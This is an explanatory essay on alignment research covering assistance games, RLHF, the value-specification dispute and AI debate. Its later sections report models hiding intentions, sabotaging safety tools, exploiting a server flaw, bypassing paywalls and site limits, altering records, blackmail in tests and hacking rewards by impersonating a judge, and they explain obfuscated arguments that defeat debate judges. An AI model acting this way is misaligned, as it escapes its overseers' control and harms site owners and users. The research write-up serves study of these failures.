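For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. Games still had fewer than 20 possible goals until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

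The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person has a plan for a house that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 space, and they share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Even after several improvements, it built only about 7% of the house.

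AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions that person took from 200 to 158.

The method also needs a realistic simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Real people had finished 80% of a house after ten minutes. Models that planned to maximise reward had finished at least 99%, and the best models that only imitated people had finished about 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75%, so they used it for the main comparison:

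| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what a person would do next | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

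The success criterion was usefulness, measured by how much of the house got built, how many actions the person needed and how helpful she found the assistant. The method worked well by that standard. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with RLHF, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because they did not think RLHF could easily be applied to the game.

The experiment doesn't test MIRI's objection. The assistant had no off switch to disable, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior was about right. Because the researchers gave people the plans, they could also check their models of human behaviour against known goals. Nobody has such a plan for human values. Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2022 that people can train an AI to pursue a clearly defined goal in an artificial world, but he doubted that they could do the same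 for goals in the real world.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train chatbots along these lines. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, and another, given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score from the judge, and one that was unsure of the task would have a reason to ask. This could produce more honest and useful assistants, but designers would also have to get the judge's criteria for success right.

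### If each side states its aim

MIRI is right that uncertainty about human values is not enough to keep an AI correctable whatever it learns. The calculations in *The Off-Switch Game* support this, because the robot's incentive to defer disappears as it becomes certain. If the goal is a useful assistant, the Minecraft results are good evidence for assistance games, and most of the objections are irrelevant.

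Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI designed to learn the right values would eventually do so. Russell expects that a sufficiently broad prior and continuing evidence from people will bring an AI close enough to human values. Yudkowsky expects any prior that people can now write to lead to a terrible outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that watching people more closely wouldn't settle the disagreement unless the designers also made the right assumptions about them.

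Correctability is itself largely a derived goal for MIRI. *Problem of fully updated deference* addresses the problem to people who think nobody yet knows how to choose the right prior. With the right prior, designers could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. Russell is more hopeful about the prior, but he doesn't want to depend on it completely. In his 2024 talk he proposed requiring developers to prove that their AIs will not do certain clearly dangerous things, such as copying themselves without permission. He added that regulators might also require an off switch as a backup. That switch would have to work even if the AI had learned the wrong values, so it would be more like Carey's small, verified module than the switch in the off-switch game.

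## Whether learning from human feedback counted as progress

In 2025, researchers were still studying assistance games in small worlds like a simplified Minecraft. By then, companies had spent several years training chatbots with a cruder kind of narrow value learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hardly anyone denies that RLHF made language models more useful, but alignment researchers disagree about whether it was also progress toward safe AI.

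### From comparisons to a trained model

Christiano and co-authors developed the method for simulated robots and Atari video games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict text from the internet, often failed to do what users asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

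About 40 paid labellers supplied the feedback. They began by writing good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. If two answers have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

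P(i over j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller picks either one is 50%. An answer with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being picked, and one with a three-point lead has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If a labeller picks an answer that the reward model scored one point lower, training narrows or reverses the gap.

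The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula used to train reward models assumes each answer has a single underlying strength, which people's choices reflect imperfectly. So if two labellers disagree because they value different things, the reward model treats their disagreement as noise. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

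In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model also pays a penalty for drifting away from the version that only imitated people. For an answer y to a prompt x, training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the new model's probability of giving that answer, π₀ is the imitating model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, so that the model would not lose other skills.

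The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes and a language model can learn to exploit them. The best policy under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). Suppose the imitating model gives a sensible answer almost always and a nonsensical one once in a million times, but the reward model mistakenly scores the nonsense five points higher. With β = 1, the odds of nonsense rise by a factor of about 148, and it appears only once in about 7,000 answers. Lowering β to 0.2 makes the optimisation stronger, and with the same reward model the odds rise by a factor of about 72 billion, so the trained model gives almost nothing but nonsense.

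### What "aligned" meant for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the definition of alignment had always been vague, and they gave their own. They wanted a model that acts as its users intend, which in practice meant being helpful, honest and harmless. Their main measure was how often labellers preferred its answers.

By this measure InstructGPT did very well. Labellers preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, against 41% of GPT-3's. The method was also competitive, since the extra training took less than 2% of the computation needed to train GPT-3.

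Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their criterion was narrow. They had aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and they did not equate those preferences with human values. They could not measure honesty, because that would mean comparing what a model writes with what it believes, so they measured whether its statements were true. They also told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. One result was that the model usually obeyed harmful requests. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

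The model had also picked up at least one unwanted habit. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected they had caused the problem by telling labellers to reward humility.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022) acknowledged that working on existing models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman AI, though it let researchers see what worked. Readers who use "alignment" to mean something like task reliability can accept the paper's claim that RLHF made GPT-3 more aligned, but those who want a guarantee for much stronger AI learn little from it either way.

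### Christiano's defence

Christiano, one of InstructGPT's co-authors, defended his work on learning from human feedback in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had never thought the simple version would be enough, because people often can't tell what an AI's actions will lead to, and because an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. He placed his hopes in harder methods such as amplification and debate, but these also depend on learning from slow and expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong once it worked.

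He therefore judged RLHF as a baseline, by whether it put researchers in a better position to work on the harder problems. He thought it did, because they could now build the simple version, watch it fail and test improvements. He also thought improved versions had a good chance of aligning AI slightly more capable than people, which would make them a useful stopgap. But he rejected the idea that any progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment.

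Christiano's standard also counts against him in one respect. He had expected debate and task decomposition to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than those methods turned out to need, so alignment researchers could have left RLHF to others for a few years and worked on something else. He called this the most compelling argument he knew against the RLHF work having had much impact.

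### What the critics were measuring

Some critics thought RLHF hides problems because it trains a model out of behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that looks fine but isn't. They thought a good technique makes dangerous flaws easier to find. Christiano replied that developers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with a weak judge and then check its work with a stronger one. He thought this was a good way to produce realistic examples of an AI misleading its overseers. He also doubted that visible problems would push companies towards deeper solutions, since they had plenty of other superficial fixes to try first.

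Critics also complained that RLHF moves a model away from the ordinary human text it learned from. They saw the model's closeness to the human world as a reason to trust it. Christiano answered that most of the changes these critics described come from training on human demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. He asked for a clearer argument or direct evidence of danger.

The longest argument was about how much RLHF had contributed to the commercial success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. One critic credited RLHF with most of that success and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT made such an impact because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy to try, and because people had not realised how good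 language models already were. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users. An outside observer guessed that it had not been trained with RLHF, while others blamed its behaviour on poor training data.

Christiano and the critic disagreed about how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Christiano thought that his own work on RLHF and language models had sped up its arrival by perhaps a few days. Another critic argued that the alignment researchers achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and that one has to compare the sizes of the harm and the benefit.

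The objection that RLHF will fail for AI whose work people cannot judge rests on a different criterion, whether the method keeps working as AI becomes more capable. *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT but predicts that it will break down as AI becomes smarter than people. Christiano also expected the simple version of RLHF to break down. A critic who demands a lasting solution and a defender who wants a stopgap can share that prediction and still disagree about whether RLHF counted as progress.

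They may also disagree about when the method will break down. Christiano thought most of the arguments for failure apply only beyond human level, and that nobody knew how far beyond. He accepted that an AI might learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions, but thought the existing arguments couldn't justify 90% confidence in this rather than 50%. If someone showed that the method fails just above human level, it would be a poor stopgap by his own standard.

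### What GPT-4 showed about specifying values

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could give sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what its users meant. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment is somewhat easier than they had thought before. Barnett stressed that he was not accusing them of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

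Barnett's argument depends on a distinction between understanding values and specifying them. An AI could understand values but keep quiet or lie about them. To specify values, people need something they can use, such as a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a rating of how good it is. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer. He thought MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write down such a function and to get an AI to care about maximising it, and that the first now looked much easier.

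Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, since getting it into the AI's predictions was easy in theory. He compared GPT-4's knowledge of human values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but are no reason to think it can.

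Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. He later described having the same conversation many times. He would point out that language models actually carry out people's intended instructions, and the other person would repeat that understanding had never been the hard part.

### Two readings of the older texts

Both sides could quote MIRI's earlier writing. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner wants to get his mother out of a burning building and asks for her to be far from its centre, so the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. Barnett took this to mean that it is hard to put everything people care about into an instruction. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the essay was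 about how complicated human values are, and so about how much people would have to get an AI to want, not about what an AI could understand.

Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the cartoon where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and presented choosing the right objective and getting an AI to pursue it as separate jobs that both needed work. In the comments on Barnett's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the difficulty was in defining a goal, even for a small task, that a powerful AI could pursue to the limit without serious side effects, not in getting the broom to understand English.

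Other passages fit MIRI's account better. In the abstract of his paper on value learning, Soares warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI's technical agenda made the same point with the example that people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. The agenda also compared learning values to learning to recognise cats in pictures, which a machine can do from examples even though nobody can write down a rule for it. Given that comparison, MIRI's researchers can hardly have thought it impossible to learn values from data.

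Barnett seems right that MIRI treated specifying values as a serious difficulty. A page from about 2015 said that even the narrower job of telling an AI how to cure cancer without bad side effects was difficult. But MIRI's staff also seem right that they never considered specifying values the main difficulty. In his reply to Barnett, Soares estimated that the whole question of what an AI should pursue made up less than 20% of the problem.

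Part of the disagreement was about timing. One participant pointed out that nobody disputed what a superintelligence would understand, and that the surprise was how much AI understood long before then. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. But he wanted to know how this would help, and compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger for advice. Another participant thought a language model was much more useful than a stranger, because it could take in the full context and advise on every decision. Someone else suggested making AIs reason in readable text, so that people could check their thinking. Yudkowsky saw the central role of language models as a small reason for hope, but the use of deep learning as a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how the networks work.

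### How good, and under how much pressure?

Barnett's success criterion was a function about as good as an average person's moral judgement. He thought a higher standard would be unreasonable, and inconsistent with MIRI's own essays, which talked about the judgements ordinary people would make. Soares wanted values that stay good when a powerful AI pursues them as hard as it can, and he did not think that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does was enough. GPT-4 nearly met Barnett's criterion, but it had not been through anything close to a test of Soares's. The nonsensical answer in the RLHF example shows how a scoring function could meet Barnett's criterion and fail Soares's.

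One reader thought that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after much more knowledge and reflection, which GPT-4 could not work out. Barnett accepted some of this, but replied that MIRI had also discussed AIs built for one limited task, which would need to understand much less about human values.

In their one attempt at a test, Barnett asked Soares for something that people could do and language models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, and asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not suggest ideas like having them pursue what people would want on reflection. He said this was only loosely related to the ability he cared about. He also said that learning values was not especially hard if an AI could be pointed at the conclusions of careful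 people instead of at a list of values. He thought it was harder to point an AI at anything at all.

MIRI's other criterion, that an AI should care about human values, was even harder to test. One participant asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. Bensinger answered that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. He argued that an AI that reasons poorly will make mistakes in many subjects, while an AI that cares less about people can be just as good at astronomy. A critic objected that developers can penalize bad preferences in training as easily as false beliefs, since they choose what to reward. Bensinger replied that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it expected this to serve that goal, and would then earn the same rewards as an AI that cared about people.

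If so, either kind of AI could behave well in training. GPT-4's conduct therefore gave MIRI's staff no reason to change their minds, but it did not confirm their view either. Vojta Kovarik, who shared much of MIRI's position, thought that current models did care about people's preferences, and that the problem was to make powerful AI care robustly. He would change his mind if developers could stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, without relying on extra filters around the model.

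### Unintended actions in 2025 and 2026

Later models act on websites and computer systems as well as answering questions, so there is more behaviour to judge. Developers now combine human feedback with other training, such as rewards for code that passes tests, and few recent findings show what RLHF alone contributed.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers trained an experimental model in coding environments the company had used to develop its Claude models. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The result supports the general worry about AI exploiting flaws in its reward, but the flaws were in the coding environments, not in people's judgements.

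On the other side, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that models trained purely to predict text have mostly not become agents with goals of their own so far, although some had feared they would. The main problem in practice has been models taking on characters that behave badly. An optimistic reply took this as evidence against the older pessimists, because the AI that companies built looks much more like a crowd of people than a ruthless optimiser.

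In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several kinds of misbehaviour on real systems. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

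These cases count most directly against InstructGPT's criterion that a model should act as its users intend, including in ways they don't spell out. People who ask an AI for data don't normally want it to get around a paywall. The cases also weaken the part of Barnett's argument that relied on models reliably following intentions, but not his claim that a model can tell people which outcomes are good. Researchers could test that claim by describing each action to Claude afterwards and asking whether it was acceptable. If Claude answered no, it would have been able to identify the right answer but acted otherwise.

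Anthropic came close to such a result when it examined more serious incidents from its cybersecurity tests. Researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and attacked anyway. That looks a lot like knowing without caring enough. But Anthropic also found that the models stuck to the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they did. These models don't much resemble the AI in Bensinger's argument, which has an unrelated goal and behaves well only as a strategy.

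The case studies that Anthropic's alignment science blog published in July 2026 are less reassuring. In them, agents altered records, hid a code change and coached a person to act for them. These cases partly support the complaint that training can produce behaviour that only looks fine. The same post noted substantial progress on older tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, but such progress is harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested.

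In 2023 Christiano hoped for realistic failures that researchers could study while the damage was still small, and he could reasonably regard all this as what he had hoped for. But even as a stopgap, the training has not been enough on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a separate classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they take effect. This does not count as success by Kovarik's standard, because the protection comes from a filter and not from the model's values.

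None of these findings shows whether RLHF breaks down once people can no longer judge an AI's work, because anyone who saw Claude submit the form or get round the fee could tell that it shouldn't have.

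## Debate as a theorem, an experiment and a training method

RLHF works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions where people can't. Their 2018 proposal contained a theorem, a small experiment and a plan for training, and researchers have since used a different success criterion for each. As a theorem, debate succeeds if honest answers win when both AIs play perfectly. As an experiment, it succeeds if people or weak AIs make fewer mistakes after watching a debate. As a training method, it succeeds if the trained AI is honest.

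### The game

In a debate, two AIs see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters are usually copies of one AI, so that neither can outwit the other. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debates.

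In an example from the 2018 paper, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check that, so if Alice has no answer, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because a debater who abandons a line of argument loses.

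Neither of them mentions beaches or the price of flights. A full comparison would branch into a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, since Alice would have raised a better objection if she had one. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues considered an empirical question.

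### What the theorem proves

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can reduce a long calculation to one easy step. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. The judge can add, and can tell whether a single number is prime, but won't check all 64. So Alice has to say how many of her 19 primes are in each half of the range, and Bob disputes one of those two counts.

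| Range | Alice's count | Her split | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 49 |

The judge sees that 49 is 7 × 7, and Alice loses. Her claims about the two halves must add up to a false total, so at least one is always false. Six splits are enough for 64 numbers, and about forty for a trillion.

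The theorem generalises this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time method, H. Its running time grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, instead of doubling with every extra digit. By itself, H can answer only the questions in a class called P. If an AI proposes a solution and H only has to check it, H can settle the questions in a larger class called NP. Large sudoku puzzles are like this, because a finished grid is quick to check even if finding it takes very long.

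With a second AI to attack the first one's statement, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates extend the pattern:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is an answer x₂, and so on, after which H decides question q in Alice's favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and complexity theorists believe it is far larger than NP.

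According to the debate theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect debaters will reach the right answer. This does not imply that an ordinary person is a suitable judge, or that any real AI can play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only".

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew the true count for every range. No real AI could know the count for a large enough range. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this gap between perfect and real debaters causes problems in practice.

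Researchers had people debate physics problems in front of judges who could not solve them. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a liar could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. But the researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the wrong step.

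Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number used as a cryptography challenge. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A liar claims that it has none, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false. If she could always tell which, she could keep narrowing the range until she had factored the number.

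Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to distrust that particular trick, but they worried more about a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The liar picks a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues both for A and for "if A, then F". If A is true, the mistake is in the second statement, and if A is false, it is in the first. With careful wording, the liar can keep splitting each statement in two this way while only one statement is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

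The judge can't side with whoever complains that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar can make the same complaint about an honest argument that is long and depends on every step. Accepting the complaint would make such honest arguments lose, but ignoring it would let long dishonest ones win. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and as far as they could tell, these looked no different from honest ones.

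The 2018 theorem is still true, because perfect debaters would find the false step. But real debaters could not, as hoped, use debate to establish conclusions whose full justification is far too long for them to go through. Barnes and Christiano now thought people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for the debaters to check with their own resources, or if it could survive a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument, and they expected the same problem to limit amplification.

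### Two new versions of the theorem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate games in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the calculation is. If an AI drafts a long contract, for example, a person would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences to give feedback on the whole document.

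In return, the AI has to be able to write out its reasoning so completely that a person with enough time could check all of it. An honest opponent can then go through every step and find the liar's mistake. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may have a short argument in terms it can judge for itself, while the version a human could judge is too long for it to produce.

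*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only one path. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. A human judges the last one. Alice scores points by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and Bob loses as many as she gains.

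Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can only guess, so she will usually pick a true subclaim, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats this one level down, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate.

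The theorem gives each player a separate guarantee. An honest Bob wins on average against a lying Alice, without using much more computation than she does, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts, so the factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice wins against any Bob, but only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most an ε probability of turning out differently, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

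For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, which gives ρ = 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. The difference is important because the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average score of only

1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the depth of the debate. For d = 5 that is about 1 in 4,000 if ρ is 4, and one in a million if ρ is 10, although the last round alone can change the score by as much as 1. Training would have to pick up a very faint signal.

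Alice loses if she has no stable argument for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because the game provides no way to distinguish her argument from a false one. Their first preprint also had a mistake in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

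Readers disagreed about how much this achieved. One admired the mathematics but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Another suggested that it should for most people, because obfuscation can no longer help false claims win, though it can still stop true ones from winning. Both can be right, given different criteria. Someone who wants to be sure that no lie is rewarded has gained a lot. Barnes and Christiano wanted to learn anything the AI knows, so by their standard it is still a failure when a true claim loses.

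### Do judges become more accurate?

The first experiment with debate used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar had to name a digit in advance, and without that rule the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

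Later researchers mostly used text, and hid it from the judge to imitate an AI that knows more than its overseer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used difficult questions about science fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers, and one debater argued for each. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations they chose, which software checked against the text. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

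| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. On these questions, this made judges more accurate in debates, where the extra skill helped the honest side more, and less accurate in consultancy.

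Consultancy is easy to beat. A judge who believes everything the consultant writes will be right exactly half the time, and the judge in this study nearly did, believing the consultant about 90% of the time according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges also agreed more often with stronger consultants, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives this as the reason stronger consultants made them less accurate.

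Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added a harder comparison: a judge that answers without help. They used several language models as judges and nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also beat the unaided judge when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, although judges did better still when they read the text themselves. On the other questions, debate had little or no advantage over the unaided judge.

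They also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use it. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the AI had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, which covered ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. It also reports more than 40 experiments with language models. Debate improved people's judgements. In one comparison of AI judges, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That drop could be due to chance. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026),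 two AIs worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% and hurt two stronger ones by about 3%.

None of these results confirms or refutes the theorem, which describes debaters that play perfectly. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory gives guarantees only once training with the judge's verdicts has converged, and almost all of these debaters were ordinary language models following a prompt. Training might reverse their results by teaching them to exploit the judge or to argue well. The theorem also depends on debaters narrowing a dispute to one step, whereas most of these judges read a short exchange and decided who was right overall. Anthropic (2023) deliberately dropped the tree of claims and trained the judge on questions with known answers. It expected this version to be less brittle, but conceded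 that some questions might become impossible to resolve.

### Training an AI through debate

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training might not find it. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both AIs become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because there are none left to expose, and then whichever AI starts lying again wins.

The first experiments that trained models to debate still measured the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) again used questions about stories hidden from the judge, and trained the judge to match its confidence to its accuracy. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became significantly more accurate in debates, but not under any of the other methods tested.

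A developer cares more about the answers the trained AI gives. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used those answers as its measure, because the team feared that models would become compelling faster than they became accurate on questions that are hard to verify. The team imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the best, and considered success in this test necessary but not sufficient. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

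In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who argued in at most 150 words that her solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won. If she won six, she got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

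They compared this with training in which Alice faced the judge alone. She soon learned to cheat by writing text in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included such text. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, her accuracy rose more slowly but stayed up. At its best, the model trained alone solved 72.6% of new problems, compared with 74.7% for the one trained by debate. A model rewarded for matching the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The players' skill levelled off without any clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared.

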